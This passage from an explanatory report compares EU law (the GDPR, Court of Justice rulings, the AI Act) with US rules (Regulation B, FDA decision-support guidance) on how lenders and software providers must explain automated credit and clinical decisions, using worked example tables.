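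The court added that a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, may be enough. An agency cannot refuse to explain by citing trade secrets. According to CDBF's commentary on the ruling, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the agency may have to show the protected information to an authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

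This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas at the bank a person decides. But in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the same court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An applicant therefore has a stronger claim to an explanation under the GDPR if employees over-rely on the system and accept almost every recommendation than if employees reach their own judgement.

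Consumer borrowers in the EU have further rights that do not depend on this question. Under a 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, they can ask the lender for a clear explanation whenever the credit assessment involved automated processing of personal data. They can also give their own view and request a review.

### What the AI Act will require of loan tools

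The AI Act classifies tools that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from those that detect fraud. Providers of these high-risk tools will have to design them so that banks can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear.

Article 14, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to enable the people who oversee such a tool to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. These people must also be able to disregard or override the output. The article comes closest to protecting the bank employee, but awareness alone may not prevent overreliance, just as recognising a manipulative design does not always prevent its influence.

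These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for loan tools and most other stand-alone systems, mainly because technical standards were late. Tools sold before the deadline will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A vendor that lawfully sells even one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the duties.

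The text does not specify whether a new explanation screen would count as a significant change. If a new screen did count, a vendor might leave a misleading screen unchanged to keep the exemption. The ban on manipulation applies to old tools as well.

The Act also gives people affected by a high-risk system a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, they can ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions a person makes based on an AI's output. A recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* is narrower, referring to decisions based "mainly" on the output.

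It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 was not postponed, so it formally took effect in August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, which may often be the case for consumer loans.

### American rules on refused credit

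American lenders have had to explain refusals since long before modern AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, lenders must give a refused applicant the reasons or explain how to request them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or achieve a qualifying score.

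The official commentary on Regulation B adds several details:

- Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.
- The reasons must relate to factors that the scoring system actually used.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear.
- The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

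The last point makes the American notice less informative than the explanation the Court of Justice described, but the American ban on omitting principal reasons is stricter than anything in that ruling. Under Regulation B, lenders that use the sample forms also must not tick the closest reason if the real one is not listed. A lender could break this rule if it let a model influenced by the neighbourhood choose "debt" from a list with no code for the neighbourhood, like the one Agarwal and colleagues used.

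### Medical software that a clinician can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses professional users more directly. American law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA explains how it interprets these criteria. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criteria in other ways.

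The FDA recommends telling clinicians in plain language which patients the software is for, what data it uses, and how its developers built and tested it. It also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. In one example, software suggests treatments for kidney failure, names the guidelines it follows, and shows how the patient matches their criteria. A menu like Practice Fusion's could not have shown such a match, because it offered opioids to patients for whom guidelines did not recommend them.

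The guidance warns against information overload and recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first, with further detail available. It also excludes software for urgent decisions, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the reasons. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A bank could apply the same reasoning to its own workload. If employees have two minutes per file, they have little chance to review an explanation that takes five minutes to check.

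Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exemption, however well it explains its output, so tools like the chest X-ray models in the JAMA trial would still be devices. For software that can qualify, the guidance mostly describes what information clinicians should receive. It says that developers may need to test usability in some cases, but sets no limit on how often clinicians may follow wrong advice.

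### Four versions of the loan explanation

Suppose the bank's tool refuses an applicant, and the bank considers sending the applicant the text the employee sees. The table applies the American rules on refused credit and the GDPR as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, assuming the GDPR covers the decision.

| Text | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| The full scoring formula | Fails, because the court ruled out complex formulas | Fails, because it does not identify the principal reasons |
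| A list of all 40 factors | Very probably fails, because it is not concise | Very probably fails, because the principal reasons are lost among the others |
| "The applicant did not reach the required score" | Fails, because it does not explain how the tool used the data | Fails, because Regulation B rules it out |
| "Debt payments take up 45% of income, and there were two late payments last year" | Probably passes if these facts really led to the refusal | Passes if these were the principal reasons |

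The list of 40 factors also matches an example by Martens and colleagues, who call an explanation irrelevant if it cites every available feature when most had no effect on the decision. The bank could make the last version safer in the EU by adding what would have changed the result, such as debt payments below 35% of income.

The two specific reasons comply only if they accurately describe how the model decided, which nobody can tell by reading them. If the postal code was also a principal reason, the American notice would be unlawful even if both stated reasons were correct. Similarly, the vague wording from the earlier example, "based on factors such as existing debt and late payments", could comply in the US if those two factors were the principal reasons, but not if it omitted a third. Only testing the model itself, for instance with paired applications, could show whether the stated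 reasons are accurate and complete.

Until the AI Act's high-risk duties take effect, none of the rules described here sets a format for what a loan officer sees, so the bank could send applicants two clear reasons while its employees work with a confusing screen. Once those duties apply, a formula or a full list of factors could still be acceptable as an extra for a trained analyst, as long as the employee can interpret the output without it.

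### Where the provider can still choose

The commentary on Regulation B does not prescribe a single method for selecting the principal reasons. Even a lender that compares the applicant with an average, the method described earlier, may use either the average of all applicants or the average of those who only just passed. In this invented example, more points are better:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who only just passed |
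|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | 20 | 32 (12 higher) | 30 (10 higher) |
| Loan amount | 15 | 24 (9 higher) | 18 (3 higher) |
| Length of employment | 10 | 15 (5 higher) | 21 (11 higher) |

A lender that gives two reasons would name debt and loan amount under the first method, but employment and debt under the second. Both methods are officially acceptable, but they would lead the applicant to try different things. Here the lender could avoid the problem by giving all three reasons, which is within the suggested maximum of four.

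European law leaves lenders a similar choice in the 60-point example, where a change in either employment or postal code would have reversed the refusal. The Court of Justice did not say which change a lender must mention when any one of several would have been enough. A bank that mentioned only employment would give a concise, intelligible and true explanation, but the applicant would not learn about the postal code.

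An applicant could argue that such an explanation does not serve its purpose, because the court linked the right to an explanation to the right to contest the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC likewise argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Someone who is told only about employment cannot challenge the use of the postal code. If courts accepted this argument, lenders would have to disclose the reasons most open to challenge, even when a more convenient explanation is equally true.
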